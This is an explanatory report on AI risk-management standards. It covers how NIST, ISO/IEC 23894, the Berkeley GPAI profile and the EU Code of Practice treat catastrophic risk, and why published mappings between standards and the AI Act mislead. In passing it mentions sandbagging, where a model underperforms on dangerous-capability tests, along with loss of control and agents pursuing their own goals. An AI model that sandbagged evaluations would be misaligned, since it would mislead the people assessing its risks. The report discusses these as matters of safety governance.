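Several groups have written supplements to the NIST and ISO guidance that try to combine the careful process in general risk standards with the severe AI risks named in companies' frameworks. The standards name few of these risks, and the frameworks skip parts of the process. How much a supplement adds depends on how far the original guidance already addresses catastrophic risk. A document may permit work on such a risk because its process is broad enough to include it, mention the risk by name, or require a company to act on it. A mapping that counts all three as coverage makes the guidance look much stronger than it is.

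### Catastrophic risk in the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) can be applied to catastrophic risks because it treats risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, which can fall on individuals, communities, society or the planet. A company could use the same process to manage the risk of a chatbot giving wrong refund advice and the risk of a model helping someone start a pandemic.

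NIST's guidance says that if an AI system presents an unacceptable level of risk, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", both its development and its release should stop "in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed".

However, that sentence is in the first part of the document, which explains concepts. The practical part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists 72 outcomes, called subcategories, under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. None of the subcategories contains the word "catastrophic", so an analyst who compared only these with a list of severe risks would find no mention of catastrophic risk and would miss the instruction to stop work in the first part.

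The framework doesn't require action on catastrophic risk. Its use is voluntary, and organisations may choose which subcategories to apply. NIST also states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. Where no law or sector rule applies, the organisation decides which risks are unacceptable, and therefore when the framework's instruction to stop applies.

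NIST gives catastrophic risk as an example of an unacceptable risk, which can fairly be read as ruling out any tolerance for it. But a company still has to decide when such a risk is "present". Almost any powerful technology carries some tiny chance of catastrophe, and NIST doesn't say how high that chance must be before a company should stop. It acknowledges that while problems in setting tolerances remain unresolved, a risk management framework may in some contexts be "not yet readily applicable".

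The drafts show how the wording developed. An early concept paper from NIST called for an emphasis on "managing the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects" and on the alignment of increasingly powerful AI. By the second draft, the instruction to stop applied in "some cases" where a system presented "the highest risk". UC Berkeley asked NIST to keep the passage. NIST kept it but made three changes:

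- It removed the word "some", which makes the instruction firmer.
- It replaced "the highest risk" with "unacceptable negative risk levels", which ties the instruction to the organisation's tolerance.
- It replaced "mitigated" with "managed", which is looser, because the subcategories list accepting a risk as one possible response.

Another problem is that under the subcategory Manage 1.2, an organisation ranks the treatment of risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". A severe risk that nobody knows how to treat could therefore end up below a minor one that is easy to fix. NIST partly guards against this by warning that a risk that is hard to measure isn't necessarily low, and by asking organisations to document the risks they can't measure.

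### Catastrophic risk in ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, is similarly broad. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guidance recommends that organisations consider regulators, affected communities and society at large as well as customers. The guidance therefore also permits work on catastrophic risk.

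ISO/IEC 23894 offers less help in identifying catastrophic risks. Ziosi and colleagues count it among the standards that committees wrote mainly for narrow AI, before general-purpose models. They cite several sources of risk from its annex, including complex environments, hardware problems, lack of transparency and technology that isn't ready for its intended use. None of these is a dangerous capability, such as the ability to design pathogens. To identify possible events, the standard recommends market data, incident reports on similar systems, usability studies and expert interviews. Expert interviews are the most likely to reveal an event that has never happened. The standard contains only guidance, so it doesn't require action on any risk.

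### The Berkeley profile

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, began work on a supplement before NIST had finished its framework. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* to turn NIST's high-level principles on catastrophic risk into steps a company could carry out. Much of that material went into a longer document, a "profile" that adapts the NIST framework to general-purpose models. Version 1.1 of the profile is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025).

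The profile keeps NIST's numbering, so a company that already uses the NIST framework can read the extra guidance for each subcategory beside the original. Barrett and colleagues also designed it to work with ISO/IEC 23894. They say the profile should help with risks from the scale on which people use these models, from misuse, and from abilities or weaknesses that developers did not expect.

Scale matters partly because many products can depend on one model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use different software to decide which patients to see first, and each program fails on one day in 1,000. On average, one hospital's program fails each day, and nearby hospitals can take some of its patients. If all 1,000 programs rely on the same model and fail together, they all fail on the same day about once every 2.7 years. The average number of failures is the same, so assessing each hospital's software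 separately would show no difference. The profile therefore lists correlated failures among the factors that can make harm severe or catastrophic, along with high-impact misuse, the ability to manipulate people, and loss of control over an AI system.

NIST lets users pick any of the 72 subcategories, but Barrett and colleagues regard nine high-priority steps in their profile as the minimum for anyone who uses it. They want developers to apply the guidance even to models that only the developers' own staff will use.

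### Help with biological weapons, step by step

Suppose a company is developing a model to answer science questions for students. The table compares the steps that each of the two documents calls for to address the possibility that someone will use the model to make a biological weapon.

| Step | NIST framework alone | Added by the Berkeley profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk (Map 1.1) | Document the intended purposes, the settings of use and possible effects on society | Identify foreseeable misuse, including help with biological weapons |
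| Set a limit (Map 1.5) | Determine and document the organisation's risk tolerance | Set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks |
| Estimate the harm (Map 5.1) | Record its likelihood and size, using past uses, incident reports or other data | Ask whether misuse could make the harm catastrophic |
| Test the model (Measure 1.1) | Choose measures, starting with the most significant risks | Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities, and track important risks that nobody can yet measure |
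| Respond (Manage 1.3) | Mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk | Use controls such as independent audits, gradual increases in scale and staged release |
| Decide (Manage 1.1) | Determine whether development or deployment should proceed | Check or update every high-priority step before deciding |

The first row probably makes the most difference. A thoughtful team could find the risk with the NIST framework alone, since one purpose of the Map function is to anticipate uses beyond the intended one. But a team that thinks mainly about students might list wrong answers and cheating, and apply every later step only to those. The Berkeley profile includes an explicit instruction to consider biological weapons, with examples of how a model might contribute, such as by helping with laboratory experiments.

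The evidence for the third row is also a problem under the NIST framework. Past uses and incident reports are good evidence about cheating, which happens often, but poor evidence about an attack that has never occurred. NIST also allows "other data", which could include dangerous-capability test results. The profile calls for such tests, and version 1.1 expanded its guidance on sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it could. If the model did this, the company might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't help with a weapon.

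Manage 1.4 is another subcategory that assumes a more ordinary product. It calls for documenting the remaining risks to organisations that acquire the system and to its end users. Most victims of a biological attack would belong to neither group, so a company could accurately report that students using the system face little danger without recording the risk to the public.

Barrett and colleagues' profile also makes it clearer who should do the work, because it assigns each task to the organisation with the best information or ability to do it. For example, a firm that builds a tutoring app on another company's model may not be able to find out whether the model has dangerous knowledge of biology, so that task goes to the model's developer.

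A developer loses some controls over a model by letting anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. NIST asks for ways to deactivate a system that performs badly, but a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise developers who plan to release weights to begin with a staged release, so they can look for serious problems while they can still withdraw the model.

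Setting the limit is still difficult. The profile's stated purpose is to prevent "risks with substantial probability of inadequately-mitigated catastrophic outcomes". Suppose the company estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 100,000 people, an average of 100 deaths a year. One manager might call that chance insubstantial, while another might find it intolerable for a homework tool. Under the profile, the first manager would at least have to defend that choice against a stated aim, whereas NIST asks only for a documented tolerance.

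Companies also don't have to follow the profile. Barrett and colleagues describe it as "soft law" that regulators can draw on when writing binding rules. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, members of the Berkeley team go further, calling for standards with criteria for unacceptable risk, a legal duty on developers to follow those standards, and regulators with the power and money to enforce that duty.

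### Other supplements

In July 2024, NIST completed its own supplement for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. This profile covers risks that are unique to generative AI or that it makes worse (NIST, 2024). According to the reprint in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, the suggested actions mainly concern governance, tracing where content came from, testing before release, and disclosing incidents. The actions on testing are the most obviously relevant to the science model. Barrett and colleagues added actions from NIST's profile to version 1.1 of their own.

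Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2024 catalogue, led by Rokas Gipiškis of the AI Standards Lab, among the collections of controls that companies can use to reduce AI risks. Such a collection can give a standards committee a starting point. But they also note that organisations following risk standards are meant to consider how well each control works, and that many controls on frontier AI have little evidence from sustained use. A committee that copied an entry into a standard would not know how much protection it was requiring.

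Another supplement, from 2025, adapts practices from nuclear power and aviation. It adds clear thresholds and quantitative analysis, which the NIST framework leaves to its users, and schedules much of the work before a model's final training run. The timing matters because a company that has already paid for the run has a strong reason to release the model.

Malcolm Murray and other researchers have worked on the calculation needed for such an analysis. As Ziosi and colleagues summarize it, their method divides an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success at each step without AI, and uses test results to estimate how much AI raises that chance. In an invented example, criminals must enter a firm's network, avoid detection and encrypt its files. Their chances of success at these steps are 50%, 10% and 40%, so the whole attack has a 2% chance of succeeding. If AI triples their chance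 of avoiding detection to 30%, the chance for the whole attack rises to 6%. With 50 attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one to three. The method links test scores to risk, which the companies' frameworks often failed to do in 2025, but its accuracy depends on the estimates for each step. The researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyber risk, where there are far more past attacks to learn from than there are for biological weapons.

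In February 2026 the Berkeley centre published a separate profile for AI agents, which carry out series of actions with little human involvement. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile covers risks that guidance centred on models misses, such as an agent setting and pursuing its own goals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the European standards in preparation would probably not address all the risks from agents.

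All the NIST-based supplements may soon need revision. NIST had planned a formal review of its *AI Risk Management Framework* by 2028, but according to the framework's website, a revised version is already in progress. If NIST renumbers the subcategories or moves the passage on catastrophic risk into them, analysts will have to redo any mapping based on the 2023 text, including the comparison in the table above.

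### Where the guidance runs out

A company could follow every supplement and still face questions that nobody has answered. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues collected 39 of them. The 29 researchers reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, using the structure of ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 and taking much of the safety content from ISO/IEC Guide 51. For each step they described established practice, what AI companies do and what frontier AI makes harder. They then wrote the unresolved questions, named who should work on each and gave it one of three labels:

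- **Missing consensus:** experts don't yet agree on the science or the technique.
- **Conflict with established practice:** what companies do, or what the technology is like, doesn't fit existing risk management.
- **Poor implementation:** there is enough agreement on what to do, but organisations don't do it well.

A count of the labels gives these totals.

| Stage | Missing consensus | Conflict with established practice | Poor implementation | Total |
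|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, including risk criteria | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Identifying risks | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysing risks | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Judging whether risks are acceptable | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reducing risks | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| **Total** | **8** | **19** | **12** | **39** |

Only about a fifth of the problems are listed because experts disagree, and most of those concern analysis. This weakens the common argument that standards for frontier AI must wait until the science is more settled. But the number of problems listed at a stage doesn't show how advanced the work is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have few because researchers don't understand it well enough to state its problems.

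All three kinds of problem arise with the science model. Listing foreseeable misuses is an implementation problem, because methods exist but most organisations don't go through misuse scenarios systematically. Setting a limit in terms of harm conflicts with established practice, since companies mostly use capability thresholds. There is no consensus on how to design tests that stay valid as models improve, and small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the result. The Berkeley profile recommends all three steps, but the company can list misuses much more reliably than it can design lasting tests.

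The label "conflict with established practice" covers almost half the problems, but it combines two different situations. Sometimes companies have departed from a method that might work, which calls for a change in their practice. Capability thresholds are an example, as researchers have proposed ways to connect them to the likelihood and severity of harm. In other cases the established method fits the technology badly, and a new one is needed. For instance, analysts use a hazard and operability study to go through a system part by part and work out what would happen if there were "more" or "less" of something than its designers intended. That works for a chemical plant with known pipes and pressures, but a general-purpose model has no comparable plan.

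Some labels are also debatable. Ziosi and colleagues class the difficulty of comparing companies' risk estimates as poor implementation, but they explain that companies have no shared baseline for measuring added risk, which sounds at least as much like missing consensus. The paper doesn't report how many people labelled each problem or how often they disagreed, so the totals are best treated as a rough guide.

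Members of the Berkeley centre and the AI Standards Lab helped write the paper, so it is not an independent review of the supplements. But it does question whether controls work, whether lists of risks give a false impression of completeness, and whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this quickly. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can't rule out dangers that its authors haven't thought of.

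### The EU Code of Practice in place of a standard

Among the documents here, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring action on catastrophic risk because it supports legal duties in the AI Act. The NIST and Berkeley documents are purely voluntary guidance. The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which roughly correspond to frontier AI. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations or if the Commission designates it.

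In the absence of harmonised standards for general-purpose models, the code does much of their work, though without the presumption of conformity. It gives developers and the AI Office a common list of things to check. In the account by Ziosi and colleagues, the code asks developers to:

- consider a model's capabilities, its tendencies, the tools it can use and the setting in which people use it;
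- work out how these could lead to actual harm;
- apply risk acceptance criteria that include a safety margin;
- involve independent outside assessors under certain conditions;
- assess the risk again after adding safeguards, and halt the release or recall the model if the risk is still unacceptable;
- explain in a report why they decided to go ahead;
- monitor the model after release.

Several of these points go beyond the NIST framework. The safety margin is the clearest example, because it gives a company a way to deal with its own uncertainty. Suppose the developer of the science model decides that no more than 30% of non-experts should be able to complete a dangerous task with its help. In a trial, 25% succeed, which is within the limit. But the testers may not have found the best way to use the model, and the developer thinks skilled users could add 10 percentage points. With a margin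 of that size, the working limit is 20%, so the model fails and needs more safeguards. Under the code, companies should allow for weak testing, for improvements in the model after the assessment, and for users who get around the safeguards.

Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks often lacked these margins, so the code identifies a practical gap. The code is less exact about how to express a risk. A company may use words, numbers or both, and the code's examples range from a score such as "moderate" to a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros. This flexibility helps when there are too few data for a credible probability. But one developer might call a risk "moderate" that another would call "critical", so a supervisor couldn't tell from the words alone which model was more dangerous.

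The Commission was stricter when it requested standards for high-risk systems, calling for objectively verifiable criteria that an undefined one-word score would hardly meet. A future standard for general-purpose models could keep the code's steps and define each risk level, so that two assessors with the same evidence would reach the same score.

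## Why mappings disagree, and how to check one

Published estimates of ISO/IEC 42001's coverage of the AI Act range from complete to rather limited. TheArtOfService's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, from a company that sells access to a compliance database, reports "100% coverage". The JRC ranked an early draft first of 22 documents in 2021, but in 2024 it found that the finished standard did not align with the Act's objectives. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) falls in between, finding that the standard contains "essential elements" for the Act's articles on risk management and quality management. These sources disagree mostly because they compared different things and used different criteria for a match.

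### Different questions about ISO/IEC 42001

TheArtOfService linked each of 38 controls from ISO/IEC 42001 to something in the Act, so its 100% is a share of the standard, although a buyer would probably take it for a share of the law. A standard whose only control was on keeping logs would also get 100%, because the Act has an article on logs. To measure coverage of the law, an analyst has to start from the legal duties and look for a control that meets each one.

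The count of 38 probably leaves out much of the standard too. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) gives 38 as the number of controls in Annex A, but the requirements on risk assessment and internal audit are in the main clauses. TheArtOfService's page for the reverse comparison divides the whole Act into 43 "controls", which is very coarse, given that Schnitzer and colleagues found 87 requirements in Articles 9 to 15 alone.

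The individual links are also loose. TheArtOfService connects control A.10.2, on allocating responsibilities, to four articles. One is Article 22, which requires non-EU providers of high-risk AI to appoint a representative in the EU. A Canadian firm that sells a CV sorter could satisfy the control by dividing responsibilities clearly among its suppliers and customers, and still have no EU representative. Another of the four, Article 54, applies only to general-purpose models. The firm can use links like these to find articles to read, but they are very weak evidence that it complies. TheArtOfService accepts that its mappings are judgements, and it reports 45 gaps alongside the 100%.

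*Interplay of ISMS and AIMS* finds "essential elements" in ISO/IEC 42001, but also cites research showing that the standard and two companion documents "do not directly address specific EU regulatory requirements". Both statements can be true because the standard supplies the risk management process that Article 9 requires, but that process lacks many of the Act's particular rules and uses a different definition of risk. An analyst comparing topics will therefore record a match where one checking whether the standard is enough to comply will record a gap.

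*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates these questions in its example of TechMed, a certified company. The certificate covers the company's process, not any particular system. The paper still expects a company in this position to have "done much of the work", but not to gain the presumption of conformity.

Mappings can also disagree because they compare different units. *Comparison and analysis of 3 Key AI documents* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2022) compares the activities an organisation would carry out under ISO/IEC 42001 with those under the proposed AI Act and under ALTAI, an EU self-assessment checklist for trustworthy AI. This is a good way to find work that a company can do once for several purposes. But two documents can share an activity such as "monitor the system" and differ on what to monitor, how often and for whose protection, so an analyst who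 compares full requirements would find fewer matches. The comparison is also dated, because it was published a year before the final version of ISO/IEC 42001 and used the Commission's original proposal for the Act.

Some authors, such as LSTI and ISOQAR, also have a commercial interest in the answer because they certify companies. LSTI's *The AI Act, a binding regulatory framework governing the use of AI* presents certification to ISO/IEC 42001 as an effective way to prepare for the Act, and ISOQAR's *ISO 42001 & EU Act* offers a roadmap for aligning the standard with the Act. Neither claim is unreasonable. The commercial interest is more likely to affect which question the author asks, since a certification body has more reason to explain what a certificate helps with than to list what it doesn't cover.

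### Crosswalks: pairs without explanations

Several of the best-known AI crosswalks (tables that pair items in two documents) are on NIST's website, which makes them look more official than they are. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* explains that users of its AI Risk Management Framework submit them, and that a listing doesn't mean that either document fully covers the other. Microsoft, for example, supplied the crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001. NIST staff check that a crosswalk reflects NIST's framework accurately and isn't an advertisement, but the listed conditions don't include a check that it reflects the ISO standard accurately.

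Three of these crosswalks use units of different sizes. The one for ISO/IEC 42001 uses the framework's 72 subcategories. The one for ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, uses the broader categories above them, and the revised one for ISO/IEC 23894 (NIST, 2025) pairs clauses with the four top-level functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Almost any risk management standard has content that matches a function as broad as Measure, so the number of empty rows in each table depends more on the size of the rows than on the standard.

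The crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001 also relies heavily on guidance. Thirteen of NIST's subcategories, Measure 2.1 to 2.13, concern evaluating AI systems for safety, bias, privacy and other issues. The crosswalk gives 45 matches for them, and 42 of these are to Annex B, which gives advice on implementing the controls in Annex A. The two annexes share their numbering, so a reader can look up the control behind each piece of advice. But the advice is not binding, so it would be wrong to count the 42 matches as requirements.

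Measure 2.7, on evaluating and documenting a system's security and resilience, shows how loose the pairs can be. NIST's listed crosswalk gives it seven matches:

- data for developing and improving the system
- roles and responsibilities
- alignment with the organisation's other policies
- the impact assessment process
- objectives for responsible development
- documentation of design and development
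- objectives for responsible use.

All seven references have some connection with security, but none is specifically about testing. The list omits the item on verification and validation, although the crosswalk uses it for the neighbouring subcategories on reliability and safety. A firm checking whether attackers could manipulate its CV sorter could follow all seven references without finding a security test.

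Joining two crosswalks makes the problem worse. NIST also lists a table that relates its framework's trustworthiness characteristics to the proposed AI Act. An analyst could go from the Act's cybersecurity duty to NIST's "secure and resilient", and from there to the ISO guidance on roles and responsibilities. Each step is defensible, but the result suggests that defining roles and responsibilities helps to cover the Act's duty to resist attacks.

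*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes the underlying weakness, which is that many mappings record that two items are related but not how. The items might be equivalent or only overlap, or one might be part of the other, help to achieve it or be a precondition for it. Mappers also often don't state a mapping's purpose or intended audience, so users have to guess what a match means and read both documents anyway.

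Under NIST's guide for cybersecurity and privacy mappings, mappers first write down the intended use, then choose a type of relationship, and only then judge the pairs. Microsoft's crosswalk has no column for the type of relationship. If it did, the link between control A.10.2 and Article 22 might read "overlaps", and readers would be less likely to mistake it for compliance.

It also contains clerical errors. Item B.3.2 is labelled "AI roles and responsibilities" in some rows and "Management review inputs", the title of clause 9.3.2, in another. These errors are minor, but they mean readers can't rely on the reference numbers without looking them up.

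### Old versions and unseen drafts

A crosswalk can go out of date when either of the documents it compares changes. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) used the final draft of the ISO standard, and the revised version followed two and a half years later. The crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42005 is dated August 2025 but cites an earlier draft, even though ISO and IEC published the finished standard the same year.

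Mappings to the European drafts have another problem: most of the text is confidential. *AI Agents Under EU Law* bases its analysis on the working documents of January 2026. Of the seven main drafts, only prEN 18286, on quality management, had been through public enquiry, so the paper could cite clauses only from that one. For the other six, it infers from the Act what any standard on the subject would have to contain. The paper explains this clearly in its account of the method, but a reader who goes straight to the results could mistake a prediction for a description of the draft.

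The same paper places the Act's cybersecurity duty in Article 15(4), its number in the 2021 proposal. In the adopted Act, the duty is in Article 15(5), and Article 15(4) covers robustness. The mistake doesn't undermine the paper's argument, but a company that copied the reference into its compliance file would check the wrong paragraph.

### Why raters disagree

Two people who use the same versions, units and question can still reach different answers, partly because they imagine different products. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of speech recognition that sometimes misunderstands certain accents. A rater who imagines it in a tool for assessing primary school pupils may consider a general accuracy clause sufficient, while one who imagines it in ambulance dispatch may not.

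What matters then is how the analyst turns several opinions into one result. In their first pass, Nativi and De Nigris kept every expert's opinion and left conflicts unresolved. Suppose three experts each mistakenly call 10% of irrelevant standards relevant. If one vote is enough, about 27% of the irrelevant standards will get into the table. If the vote has to be unanimous, only 0.1% will, but the experts will then throw out many standards that they should have kept. If each of them overlooks 20% of the relevant ones, unanimity loses 49%, compared with less than 1% when one vote is enough. (These figures assume that the experts' mistakes are independent.)

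Keeping every opinion was therefore sensible for a list of documents to read in full, but it made the table a poor measure of coverage.

### Measuring agreement: an invented example

Suppose a consultant and a lawyer read 20 clauses of a standard, each paired with a legal duty, and separately decide whether each clause covers its duty. They then compare answers, agree on a stricter rule and decide again.

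| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes | 8 | 8 |
| Only the consultant answers yes | 6 | 1 |
| Only the lawyer answers yes | 1 | 1 |
| Both answer no | 5 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 65% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 48% | 50.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Raw agreement is the share of clauses on which the two give the same answer, which is 13 out of 20 in the first round. This sounds fairly good, but two people who guessed would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

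kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the first round the consultant answers yes to 14 clauses (70%) and the lawyer to 9 (45%). If each had answered at random in these proportions, both would have said yes 0.70 × 0.45 = 31.5% of the time and no 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 48%. Observed agreement is 65%, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

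The pattern of the disagreements is more useful than their number. Only the consultant said yes in six of them, and only the lawyer in one. This suggests that they are applying different rules, since carelessness alone would probably have split the disagreements about evenly. The consultant has been accepting any clause on the right topic, while the lawyer has been asking whether a company that followed the clause would meet the duty. They agree to use the lawyer's question and to count only clauses with "shall". The consultant then changes five answers, and kappa rises to 0.80.

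The consultant's coverage estimate drops from 70% to 45% in the process, although the standard hasn't changed. If the consultant had worked alone and published the 70%, readers couldn't have known that it depended on a generous rule.

Kappa is also imprecise with only 20 clauses. It would have been 0.90 if the consultant had changed one more answer. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't prove the raters were right, because two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

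### A security audit with high agreement and misleading scores

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, show that agreement and accuracy can differ widely. They audited three documents that some organisations treat as security guidance: the NIST framework, ALTAI, and a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The researchers acknowledge that none of the three is mainly about security.

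Five researchers read the documents line by line and separately logged every "security concern", meaning a recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for more than two raters. Alpha was 0.84 for the ICO toolkit, 0.88 for NIST and 0.90 for ALTAI, which all count as high. Four industry experts then reviewed a sample of the concerns, and a sampled concern stayed on the list only if at least three experts accepted it.

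The experts' review was valuable because practitioners sometimes read a sentence differently from the researchers. For example, the researchers had thought the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer was too vague to enforce. After talking to the experts, they accepted that a company could make it enforceable by documenting each consultation.

The final list has 136 concerns, and many are useful. For example, the researchers point out that the NIST material doesn't define "acceptable limits", so two companies could interpret the phrase very differently. The problem is with the scores. The paper's summary reports that NIST leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed and that 80% of the ICO toolkit's high-risk concerns remain unresolved. But the formula divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns the researchers found in that document.

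A document with one serious flaw and no others would therefore score 100%, while one with 50 serious flaws and 50 minor ones would score 50%. The percentage doesn't measure how many known threats to AI a document fails to address, because the researchers never compared the documents with a list of threats.

The published percentages don't match the published counts either.

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published percentage |
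|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

The counts make the three documents look almost the same. (One table in the paper swaps the figures for NIST and ALTAI. The table above follows the detailed chapters.)

Two other scores depend mainly on how the researchers grouped the concerns. They sorted the concerns by root cause, such as an under-defined process or an ambiguous specification, and calculated each cause's share of the total risk. They reported an average share of 0.33 for ALTAI and 0.25 for the other two. These averages depend only on the number of root causes, because the shares always add up to 1. ALTAI's concerns have three root causes and the others have four, so the averages are 1/3 and 1/4 whatever the risks are.

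The "Attack Vector Potential Index" has a similar flaw. It multiplies each root cause's share of the concerns by its share of the risk, then adds up the results. Ignoring risk and squaring each share of the concerns gives ALTAI (19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² = 0.51, which is the published score. The same shortcut gives the published 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the ICO. The index is therefore high when most concerns share one root cause, and it doesn't measure how attackers could get in. Splitting "under-defined process" into two categories would lower ALTAI's score without any change to the checklist.

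Madhavan and colleagues repeated the headline figures in the summary of their July 2025 revision. Their high alpha is good evidence that several careful readers would find similar weaknesses in these documents, but it doesn't support the scores, because the raters agreed on the concerns and the errors came later, in the arithmetic.

### Mappings made by software

With software, a company can publish far more mappings than people can check. TheArtOfService, which advertises "AI-powered compliance intelligence", offers more than 309,000 mappings across 686 frameworks. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take one person about 25,750 hours, or roughly 15 years of full-time work.

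A language model could do the first round of matching, but a company should test it as it would test a human rater. The company can have two people judge a sample of pairs separately and settle their differences, then compare the model's answers with the agreed ones. Asking the same model twice is a poor substitute because the model can repeat its mistakes.

Accuracy alone can be misleading because most clauses are unrelated to most duties. Suppose the sample has 100 pairs and only 10 are real matches. A program that always answers "no match" is right 90% of the time but finds none of the matches, and its kappa is 0. The company should count false matches and missed matches separately. A false match is usually worse for compliance because it can lead the company to stop looking for a way to meet the duty, while a missed match mostly creates some unnecessary work.

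A mapping also depends on which text the software receives. Because ISO charges for its standards, a free tool may have only the clause titles, and a title such as "Allocating responsibilities" gives the topic without showing what the clause requires.

### Checks for a reader who is handed a mapping

1. Find out what any percentage is a percentage of. For coverage of the AI Act, the total should be a list of legal duties.
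2. Check the date and version of both texts, then look up one article number in the current Act. Cybersecurity is a good test, because its paragraph number changed between the proposal and the adopted law.
3. Pick the three duties that matter most for the product and read both passages in full. If a company could follow the clause and still break the law, the match is only topical.
4. Look for "shall" in the matched clause, and be suspicious if most references lead to guidance.
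5. Ask how many people judged each match, whether they worked separately and what they did when they disagreed.
6. Recalculate one score from the published counts.
7. Find out who made the mapping and what they sell. Gaps that an author reports against their own interest deserve extra weight.

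## Gaps that a new standard may be unable to close

An accurate mapping shows what a standard leaves out, but not why. A standards committee can fill some gaps by adding a few clauses, but better drafting will not close others, either because nobody knows how to test the property in question or because closing the gap requires a decision the committee has no authority to make.

### Three causes of a gap

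Logging was a gap mainly because nobody had written the requirements. Recording timestamps and software versions is neither scientifically difficult nor politically sensitive, but in 2024 the JRC still had to ask for a minimum list of what AI systems should log. The remedy was to write a standard, and ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, was out for enquiry by February 2026. ETUC reported that it should support the Act's article on record keeping at least in part.

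Robustness in unfamiliar conditions is a harder problem. Suppose a camera system stops a machine when someone comes too close, and it makes no mistakes in 300 test scenes. If future scenes resemble the tested ones, its maker can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. But another factory may have different lighting, and the test can't show how much worse the system will do there. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe evaluation methods as immature and warn that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. Nobody could verify compliance with a requirement such as "the system shall remain reliable in new conditions". This gap calls for research. In the meantime, a standard can require gradual release and monitoring, which Bisconti and Galisai suggest where nobody knows the right threshold.

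Closing some gaps requires a legal or political choice. Suppose 300 women and 700 men apply for a job, and a program has to shortlist 50 of them. It could choose 25 women and 25 men, or match the applicant pool with 15 women and 35 men. James Davenport, a British member of JTC 21, used a shortlisting program to make this point in an interview for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. He said no UK or EU law specified which pattern was right, but a program has to follow one. More drafting or research won't settle this, so legislators, the Commission or the courts have to decide.

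Many gaps have more than one cause. International standards long lacked requirements on bias, researchers still disagree about how to detect and reduce it, and somebody has to decide how much difference between groups is acceptable. If an analyst reports only that "no standard covers bias", a committee could respond with a clause requiring "appropriate" measures. The next analyst to map the standards would then record bias as covered, even though nobody had decided how much difference is acceptable.

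### The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument

The institute's report *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) argued that neither the AI Act nor its standards were likely to answer the value questions in the essential requirements. EU product law is supposed to leave political decisions to legislators and technical ones to standards bodies. The EU law on watercraft, for example, sets maximum noise levels in decibels, so a standards committee only has to work out how to meet them. The proposed AI Act instead required "acceptable" remaining risk and "appropriate" accuracy. It also referred to the state of the art, but fundamental rights have no unit of measurement like the decibel, and protecting one right can interfere with another.

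The experts on JTC 21 didn't want to answer these questions themselves. One of them, Ansgar Koene, told Galvagna that they "dance around" them because they feel they "do not have the right" to decide. Another, David Filip, said a committee could work out how to reduce the number of workers killed by machinery, but not how much loss of privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury. If legislators leave that question to the committee and the committee leaves it to providers, each provider will choose its own answer.

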